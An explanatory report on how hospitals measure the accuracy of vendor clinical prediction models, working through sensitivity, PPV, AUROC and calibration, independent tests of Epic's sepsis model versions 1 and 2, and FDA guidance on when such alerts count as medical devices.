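# What hospitals owe patients when a vendor's clinical prediction model underperforms

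## Vendor risk scores in hospitals and how their accuracy is measured

A clinical prediction model is software that uses data from a patient's record to estimate the patient's risk of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), cardiac arrest or readmission to hospital. Its output is usually a single number, called a risk score, which ranks patients from low risk to high. Some hospitals build their own models, but most get them from a vendor, usually the company that supplies their electronic health record. The accuracy figures in the vendor's documents then come from other hospitals' patients, and the model may be less accurate for the buying hospital's own patients, either from the start or after some years. What the hospital must do about that depends on regulation, its contract with the vendor and negligence law, and applying any of these requires a way to measure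 the score's accuracy.

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, class these models as predictive AI, as distinct from generative AI, which produces text or images. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within the health record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Of those hospitals, 80% had models from their record vendor, and about nine in ten used predictive AI to forecast inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Size and money seem to matter, since 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI but only 37% of independent hospitals did. The figures come from a survey that about half of the hospitals answered.

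### From the record to the bedside

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, describe how Stanford Hospital in California used one vendor score, the Epic Deterioration Index. The software, from the record supplier Epic Systems, uses 31 clinical measures in the patient's record to compute a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. After testing the index on 6,232 of its own patients (a local validation), the hospital set the alert threshold at 65. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and physician received an automatic alert with instructions to hold a short huddle, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. They then decided for themselves what to do.

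The protocol for the Stanford work, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, describes a system with three parts: the model, the mechanism that delivers its output, and the workflow of the staff who respond. Accuracy measures test only the model. Gallo and colleagues estimated that the alert reduced escalations of care (emergency team calls, moves to intensive care, cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points among patients at the threshold, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1. They attribute the reduction to the whole system rather than the score alone. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model's benefit can also disappear while its accuracy stays the same, because alerts no longer prompt staff to act.

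### Who takes part

The vendor chooses the training data and the event to predict, and reports how well the model performed. The hospital decides whether to use the model, at what threshold and in which wards. Its informatics staff connect the model to live data and are usually the only people who can retrieve all the scores at once. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI named more than one body accountable for evaluating it, most often a dedicated AI committee (66%) or department heads (60%), and least often IT staff (41%). They compare this arrangement to the layered controls in banks, but each body may also assume that another has evaluated the model.

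Clinicians who receive an alert must act on it or override it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) observes that clinicians are held responsible for either choice, though few have seen the validation data, while vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service and institutions point to the vendor's certifications. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration review some of this software as a medical device, but much of it falls outside conventional oversight. The patient suffers the consequences of a missed or needless alert, and may never learn that a score existed.

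### The measures, worked through on 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis score on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. The numbers are invented.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (at or above the alert threshold) | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags (30 of 50, or 60%). Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves unflagged (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis (30 of 125, or 24%). The reciprocal of PPV is the number needed to evaluate, which here means that staff must examine about four flagged patients for each case they find. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*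 that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on an outcome that nobody knows yet when the alert goes off. PPV is conditional on the alert itself, which is the only information the nurse has at that point.

Some other measures look good for almost any model of a rare event. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have sepsis, is 855 of 875, or 98%. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is 88.5%. A model that never flagged anyone would score 95% on both.

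Moving the threshold changes all of these. At a lower one, the model might catch 40 of the 50 septic patients and flag 190 of the other 950. Sensitivity would rise to 80% and PPV would fall to 17%, with ten more cases caught and 95 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile is a medical judgment, which Van Calster and colleagues show how to make explicit. A clinician who would act at a predicted risk of 10% in effect accepts nine false alarms for each true one, so net benefit is calculated by subtracting one ninth of the false positives from the true positives. If the threshold in the table corresponds to a 10% risk, the result is 30 − 95/9, or about 19 per 1,000 patients, equivalent to finding 19 cases with no false alarms. Treating everybody as septic gives 50 − 950/9, or about −56, and treating nobody gives zero, so by this measure the model is worth using.

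AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold, so it cannot be calculated from the table. If every patient who developed sepsis is paired with every patient who did not, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the septic patient had the higher score. With 50 septic patients and 950 others, there are 47,500 pairs. If the septic patient scored higher in 40,375 of them, AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores for clinical deterioration over 362,926 encounters. The best, a machine-learning model called eCARTv5, had an AUROC of 0.895, and the National Early Warning Score, which uses no AI, had an AUROC of 0.831.

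Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the event occurs. If the predicted risks of the 1,000 patients add up to 80 expected cases and 50 occur, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 0.63 and the model overstates risk on average. A calibration plot makes the same comparison at different levels of risk, showing, for example, whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk near 20% developed sepsis. AUROC cannot reveal poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every predicted risk is divided by 100. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, but even the sickest patients now fall below any sensible threshold. Some vendor scores are not probabilities, so a 30 on a scale of 0 to 100 need not mean a 30% risk. The hospital then has to find out how often the event occurs among its own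 patients who score 30.

All of these numbers depend on the outcome label, the rule for which records count as sepsis. Billing codes and Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires suspected infection and organ dysfunction, identify different groups of patients. Sepsis-3 can also be applied in different ways, and two studies of the second version of Epic's sepsis model both report results for "Sepsis-3" using different criteria. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used a quick bedside score for organ dysfunction. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used the full organ-failure score and also required at least two doses of antibiotics.

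### Good ranking, mostly false alarms

A model can rank patients very well and still produce alerts that are mostly wrong. The reason is arithmetic. With prevalence as the share of patients who have the event:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If sensitivity stays at 60% and specificity at 90%, but 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis instead of 50, the model flags 6 of the 10 and 99 of the other 990. PPV drops from 24% to under 6%, while AUROC can stay the same. The same thing happens in real hospitals. With thresholds that gave 60% sensitivity at each site, Wong and colleagues recorded an AUROC of 0.92 and a PPV of 20% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and an AUROC of 0.85 and a PPV of 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth, but its alerts were less reliable there because sepsis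 was about three times as common in Oregon.

Statisticians disagree about whether AUROC is misleading for rare events. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) argue that it is in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* ("C-statistic" is another name for AUROC). They compare two sample scores. One has an AUROC of 0.93 and generates 16 calls a day per 100 patients, of which one in nine is right. The other has an AUROC of 0.88 and misses somewhat more cases, but it generates six calls a day, of which one in three is right. Many wards would prefer the second. Pinker (2018), in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, likewise found it unclear what an AUROC of 95% for predicting death within 24 hours meant clinically. Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since it measures ranking and was never meant to measure anything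 else. But they also hold that no value of AUROC makes a model useful, and they want net benefit reported beside it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether "misleading" is the right word. On either view, a hospital needs more than a vendor's AUROC to decide whether to switch on the alert.

A model with a low positive predictive value (PPV) can still be worth using. Romero-Brufau and colleagues accept PPVs well under 50% when the event is deadly and the bedside check is brief. At Stanford's alert threshold of 65, PPV and sensitivity were both about 20%, and the alert was associated with fewer escalations.

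### Per stay or per prediction

The table above gives each patient one score, but a model that runs every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day, so the evaluator has to decide which ones to count. In a per-stay analysis, the evaluator uses only each patient's highest score. For patients who develop sepsis, this is the highest score before onset, often within a set window, and for everyone else it is the highest score at any time during the stay. In a per-prediction analysis, the evaluator counts every score, or every score at regular intervals, and marks each one right or wrong according to whether sepsis follows within a fixed number of hours. If the score of a patient without sepsis crosses the threshold 12 times in a night, that is one false positive by the first method and 12 by the second.

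Tuttle and colleagues measured accuracy per stay and per prediction on the same 31,951 stays. Per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Per prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

Part of the gap arises because the per-stay method chooses which score to judge by looking back from the moment sepsis began, which no clinician can do. It also excludes false alarms that a septic patient set off days before the window opened. Length of stay contributes to the gap as well, because patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours and had little time to trigger a false alarm, while patients with sepsis stayed a median of 6.8 days.

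The gap between per-stay and per-prediction accuracy depends on the analyst's choices about time windows and averaging. With a four-hour window, Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in AUROC, from 0.82–0.92 per stay to 0.75–0.86 per prediction, though PPV fell to between 2% and 4%. Per-stay figures are a reasonable guide if the score is used to put a patient on a watchlist once, but per-prediction figures are closer to what a nurse experiences when every alert interrupts their work.

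### Why nobody notices

Unlike a failed infusion pump, which stops or sounds an alarm, a prediction model that has lost its accuracy keeps producing scores that look the same as before. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) calls this silent performance degradation. The patients the model misses are also hard to identify, because they look like patients who fell ill in the ordinary way. Karandeep Singh, who helped test Epic's first sepsis model, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not". Clinicians also catch many cases unaided, and if a nurse spots the fever and the patient gets antibiotics on time, nobody records that the model failed to flag the case.

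Individual false alarms are more visible, but no one sees the total. If the 95 false alarms in the table are spread among 60 nurses, each nurse has dismissed one or two, which feels like a minor nuisance.

Performance is also hard to measure. Kopanitsa found that outcome data arrive late because of documentation delays. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that clinicians who respond to a score may prevent the event it predicted, so a correct warning is recorded as a false one. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) stresses that averages can hide poor performance in one group of patients. In the per-stay data of Tuttle and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, the age group with the most sepsis.

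How often hospitals check a model's performance after deployment is uncertain. Abdelqader and colleagues write that most deployed tools never undergo systematic re-evaluation. In the survey that Chang and colleagues analyzed, 79% of hospitals using predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring after go-live, and 58% reported it for most or all of their models. These figures are self-reported, and a brief quarterly check of average performance might well have counted as monitoring.

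### Never accurate here, or accurate once

A model with poor results may never have performed at the hospital as the vendor stated. Epic's first sepsis model is the standard example, with an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan against the vendor's 0.76 to 0.83. Differences in the patients, the outcome label, or the method of counting can cause such a gap. The hospital can test the model on its own records to find the gap before any clinician sees a score.

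A model can also pass its test and then get worse. Kopanitsa followed four deployed systems in one large healthcare organization, and none kept the performance it had shown at validation, a decline that only repeated measurement would have caught. Calibration often worsened before any change in ranking was detectable. Four anonymous systems are little evidence of how common such declines are, but they are enough to establish that a sound test before go-live does not rule them out.

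Whether a model's accuracy has fallen or was always at its current level matters when the hospital wants to repair the model or hold the vendor to its figures. If nobody measured the model at the start, the hospital can't tell whether an AUROC of 0.70 in the third year is a fall from 0.85 or the model's accuracy all along.

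## The Epic Sepsis Model: what independent tests found

The Epic Sepsis Model's performance at the University of Michigan, where its AUROC was lower than the vendor had reported, is probably the best documented case of a vendor's risk score falling short. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when researchers published that result in 2021. Other groups have tested it since, and Epic defended it before releasing a second version. More than a hundred healthcare organizations were still using the first version in 2025.

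### How Epic built version 1

Epic released version 1 in 2018, according to Wong and colleagues, although a Colorado health system had a license for it a year earlier. The model is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each of a patient's inputs by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 100. The penalty shrinks the weights during training, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. Epic trained it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

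In the model's training data, a patient counted as septic if the hospital had billed the case as sepsis, and the onset was the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh objected in the University of Michigan release that hospitals and departments bill differently. He also pointed out that Epic had in effect trained the model to find the cases clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize them. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the score could rise because a doctor who already suspected an infection had prescribed them.

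Epic's documents gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), a Colorado study with an Epic employee among its authors, examined 8,206 stays at five hospitals, also using billing codes as the label. The model's AUROC was 0.73, which was below Epic's range but better than the 0.62 of the early warning score the hospitals already used. At a threshold of 5, the model had a sensitivity of 66% and a PPV of 44%. The PPV was high partly because 18% of stays had a sepsis code.

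However, the score reached 5 a median of seven hours after the first lactate blood test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues noted that the model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

In June 2021 Singh, Andrew Wong and others at Michigan published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as the first independent validation of the model. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that they analyzed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Their sepsis label was stricter than a billing code. According to ACDIS's *Roughly 10% discrepancy in software sepsis prediction model, JAMA says*, it combined two definitions: the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and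 a diagnosis code backed by two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later used data from the same hospital in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. According to them, the 2021 researchers counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis and excluded stays in which the model could have alerted staff. The alerts therefore could not change the care being studied.

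The AUROC was 0.63. Its 95% confidence interval, which *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives as 0.62 to 0.64, is far too narrow for chance to explain the distance from 0.76. Mind Matters' *An Epic Failure* (2021) reproduces the counts at Michigan's alert threshold of 6:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
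| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other two thirds. It flagged 6,971 stays in all, so its positive predictive value was 12%, and clinicians would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The score did better than chance, since flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught 18% of those with sepsis, and under 7% of the flags would have been right. But 5.4% of unflagged stays also involved sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so a low score offered little reassurance.

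These figures are per hospital stay. Healthcare Innovation reports that if clinicians had re-examined a patient every time the score exceeded 6, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

In 183 of all 2,552 septic stays (7%), the model flagged a patient whom clinicians had missed, which the researchers defined as a patient who received no antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterward. This widely quoted result is easy to misread. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, wrote that the model found only 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians had missed, but the 7% is a share of all septic stays.

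The model flagged more than 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians treated late; an estimate from Healthcare Innovation's figures is 21%. Of the 1,709 septic patients the model did not flag, 60% still received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. Adding the 183 patients the model flagged who were also treated late gives a total of roughly 870. The model's other 660 correct flags, out of 843, were for patients who received prompt antibiotics without any alert.

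### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings at once. In the statement Jercich quotes, the company said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the analysis and tuning a hospital must do before going live. According to Epic, they had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one.

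Epic is right that a higher threshold would have reduced the 6,128 false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than 33% of the septic patients. The AUROC is 0.63 wherever the hospital sets the alert. Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's hospital operations committee chose the alert threshold of 6 from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Retraining the model on local patients would have tuned it more thoroughly, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1 as having static coefficients, meaning that its weights were the same everywhere.

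Epic also cited the 7% figure in the model's favor, saying that the model would likely have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". That would be a real benefit for one hospital in ten months if the alerts had led to earlier treatment, but the study could not show whether they would have. To reach those 183 patients, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 stays per patient.

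The researchers had complained that the documents on the model's performance were confidential and had not been peer-reviewed. Epic replied that customers' administrators could see the full formula and all the inputs, and that accuracy figures were on its customer website, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Those figures are still Epic's own, so they do not answer the complaint. But access to the inputs weakens any excuse for the hospitals, because an administrator could have seen that they included antibiotics.

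Epic also argued that the model had helped patients elsewhere. In 2021 it cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. In 2024, after a second critical paper from Michigan, a spokesperson cited 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, without an increase in antibiotic use (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

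The 44% comes from *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023), which compared one center before and after it began using the score as a screening test. This design cannot separate the score's effect from anything else that changed at the hospital over the same period, and Cull and colleagues call their study hypothesis generating. The evidence on antibiotics conflicts, since Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others that found no improvement in the time to treatment. These findings don't contradict the 0.63, because a score that ranks patients poorly can still help some of them if the alert makes a nurse look again. But the claim of benefit rests mainly on studies with weak designs.

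Singh defended Epic's figures better than the company did. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. If he is right, scoring the model on Michigan's patients with a method closer to Epic's should raise the AUROC toward Epic's figures.

### Scores from before treatment began

Kamran and colleagues analyzed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They calculated accuracy in three ways, using each patient's highest score and keeping the threshold at 6.

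| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When every score was included, the model performed better than Epic had ever reported. Excluding scores recorded after sepsis began reproduced the 2021 result almost exactly. The choice of which scores to count is therefore enough to explain the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, even if both sides calculated correctly. But a score that rises after diagnosis cannot give clinicians early warning.

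The last row of the table shows the strictest test. Kamran and colleagues treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first such order, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. When they used one type of order at a time as the cutoff, the AUROC fell most for blood cultures, to 0.53, and least for fluids, to 0.61.

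Statisticians call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs include information that reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

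Early predictions are also harder, so leakage does not explain the whole decline. Septic patients' records held a median of 22 clinical orders when treatment began and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, excluding anything clinicians had ordered. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the Epic model's decline therefore reflects the harder task, and the rest is consistent with reliance on clinicians' actions. The analysis is limited by its use of a lactate order as a proxy for suspicion of sepsis and by its data coming from one medical center. For a hospital deciding whether to send alerts, though, the size of the decline matters more than its cause, because before clinicians at Michigan had acted,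 the alert did not help identify which patients would develop sepsis.

### Different hospitals, different results

Tuttle and colleagues report that external validations of version 1 found AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83. That range reflects differences in method as well as differences between hospitals, as the three Michigan figures show. Wong and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running version 1 in the background at four health systems and scoring it by the same rules at each. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so in at least one system it did as well as Epic had said it would.

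Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University looked for the reason in more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that they found the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The study period included the start of the pandemic, when the model's alerts jumped even though hospitals had fewer patients, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

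The prevalence of sepsis does not by itself change AUROC, but AUROC falls when patients without sepsis closely resemble those with it. On a cancer ward, many patients without sepsis have fevers, abnormal blood counts and low blood pressure. The researchers suggested that the model may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

Harris Health in Houston tested version 1 in the emergency departments of its two county hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 145,885 encounters from 2023, using a threshold of 6. Staff received an alert in 7,183 encounters, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of those, a PPV of 7.6%. The authors calculated a sensitivity of 14.7%.

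The results depend heavily on the time window. Another 1,703 alerts were for patients who had sepsis, but not within six hours after the alert, so they count as false alarms under the six-hour window. Over the whole encounter, PPV was 31% and sensitivity was 41%. However, the longer window makes the model look better than it is, because half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes.

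The model did not clearly outperform older, simpler tools either. A 2023 study compared it with three bedside scores that use no machine learning. According to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic's model was more accurate at its highest thresholds, but it missed a larger share of true cases and warned later.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Epic replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3, and hospitals can now retrain the model on their own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three internal test sites. Wong and colleagues cite a February 2025 video call with two people at Epic as their source for those figures. By then, hospitals had been able to buy the model for more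 than two years.

Their own study, published in February 2026, is the largest independent test of version 2. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, 7,401 of them with sepsis. Two of its authors, Wong and Singh, had also worked on the 2021 paper, so they had no record of going easy on Epic. Each system had retrained the model locally before switching it on. To compare sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the septic patients:

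| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Septic encounters left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the vendor's AUROC held up. Three of the four systems were within Epic's range or above it, and Michigan was just below.

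The thresholds are more troubling for a hospital that wants to copy another hospital's settings. Even after local retraining, the threshold for 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold, it would catch well under 60% of its septic patients, and Emory would get many more false alarms with Michigan's. Tuttle and colleagues give Epic's suggested starting point for evaluation as 25, which would not have produced 60% sensitivity at any of the four sites.

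The last row of the table adjusts the 60% sensitivity to include septic patients left out of the analysis. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour when the patient had no complete blood count, because the model is unreliable without one. This excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour. If they count as cases the model did not flag, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory, with the other two in between. Some of these patients may have been so visibly ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert, but the model had no usable score for them, and they made up nearly a third of septic patients at Michigan.

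Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients version 1 flagged had sepsis, so staff had to examine 7 to 14 flagged patients to find one case. With version 2, they had to examine 4 to 8.

Version 2 also did better on the test that version 1 had failed badly at Michigan. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues saw a larger fall, to 0.75, when they excluded scores from after the first lactate order.

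The study's design gives reasons to discount these results somewhat. The model's alerts were live during the study, so an alert could lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis, and so help make its own prediction correct. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed from earlier years, and each hospital had already been using alerts from version 1. The definition also leaves out septic patients whom nobody treated, the kind an early warning is supposed to find. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

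The number of alerts remains a problem. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing, which suppresses further alerts for a patient for some hours after one fires. They found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. Tuttle and colleagues, who tested the version without local retraining, found that an eight-hour silence also lowered the per-prediction AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. They think this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and the silence then suppresses the timely alert. Silencing changes how the whole alert system performs, so a hospital that uses it should test the system with silencing turned on.

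### Hospitals still on version 1

Fierce Healthcare reported 170 customers for the model in 2021. Dutta and colleagues report that, by Epic's count, 125 healthcare organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2 in May 2025. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organizations still used version 1, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after Epic released a replacement.

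A hospital in the second group can no longer treat Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 as a forecast for its own patients. But the published tests do not prove that version 1 fails there. It reached 0.84 at one of the four systems, and the nine-hospital study suggests it would do decently at a small community hospital with few cancer patients. Results vary too widely for a hospital to judge the model by other hospitals' figures, and it can check the scores and outcomes in its own records.

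Even a respectable local AUROC would not show whether the scores rise before clinicians act, since version 1 could look excellent at Michigan and still give doctors no new information. Nor would it explain why the hospital has not moved to version 2, which beat version 1 in every comparison Wong and colleagues made. Moving takes staff time and, for local retraining, a large set of past records. A hospital short of both might reasonably need a year, but having no local test and no plan to replace the model is harder to defend.

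Harris Health, for example, switched on version 1 across its system in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan results and about a month after Epic released version 2. It had collected data beforehand for quality assurance. The evaluation that found a median warning time of zero minutes appeared in November 2024 and covered the year following the launch, when the alerts were already interrupting doctors and nurses.

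## Laws and standards that bind the hospital

No American statute or regulation sets a minimum accuracy for a vendor's risk score on the buying hospital's patients. Harris Health could switch on version 1 of the Epic model in 2022, well after the Michigan results, without breaking any such rule. Existing rules mostly bind the vendor, or bind the hospital on something other than accuracy.

To work out which laws and standards apply to a model, the hospital needs to know what staff do when the score rises and how fast they must act, because that largely decides whether the software is a medical device. It also needs to know whether the inputs include traits such as age, sex or race, whether the model came with a federally certified health record, and which state or country has jurisdiction. The practical starting point is a list of the models in use that records these facts, and someone has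 to be responsible for it.

### When an alert counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The agency explains how it interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it issued on January 6, 2026, and reissued with a small correction on January 29.

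Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a lab result or a diagnosis in the record.
3. It supports a clinician's decision with recommendations and does not issue a specific diagnosis or directive.
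4. It lets the clinician review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. The agency reasons that such software fails the third criterion because an alarm is a specific output, and the fourth because it supports an urgent decision. A nurse who has minutes to act has no time to examine how the model reached its score. People also rely more on automated advice when they are rushed, a tendency the agency calls automation bias.

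Alerts for clinical deterioration also count as medical devices under the FDA's criteria. The agency's example is software that reads hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate from the record and warns a clinician that the patient is getting worse. The FDA says this software fails all four criteria for exclusion, partly because it analyzes repeated measurements, which the agency considers a pattern, rather than a few routine vital signs, which it generally does not. The Epic Deterioration Index uses many more inputs, so the example doesn't match it exactly. But an alert that prompts a nurse and a physician to confer immediately supports an urgent decision, whatever its inputs are.

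Longer-range predictions are harder to classify. The FDA is willing not to regulate some software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A 30-day readmission score that a discharge planner consults the day before the patient leaves seems closer to the first case. It would still have to meet the fourth criterion, for which the agency recommends a plain description of the inputs, the development data and the validation results. Predicting readmission does not by itself exempt software, since the FDA counts software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily heart rate and oxygen readings as a device.

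The FDA's January guidance changed little for hospital alerts, though Commissioner Marty Makary presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The National Law Review points out that the FDA removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third criterion. Such software still fails the fourth criterion, so a sepsis alert remains a device.

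The guidance is not legally binding. It explains how the FDA interprets a binding statute, and a vendor that interprets the statute differently can sell its product and wait to see whether the FDA objects. The duty to seek authorization before marketing a device falls on the manufacturer, not on the hospital that buys it. The FDA considers accuracy when it assesses whether a device is safe and effective, but the evidence comes from the manufacturer's studies, not from the buying hospital's patients.

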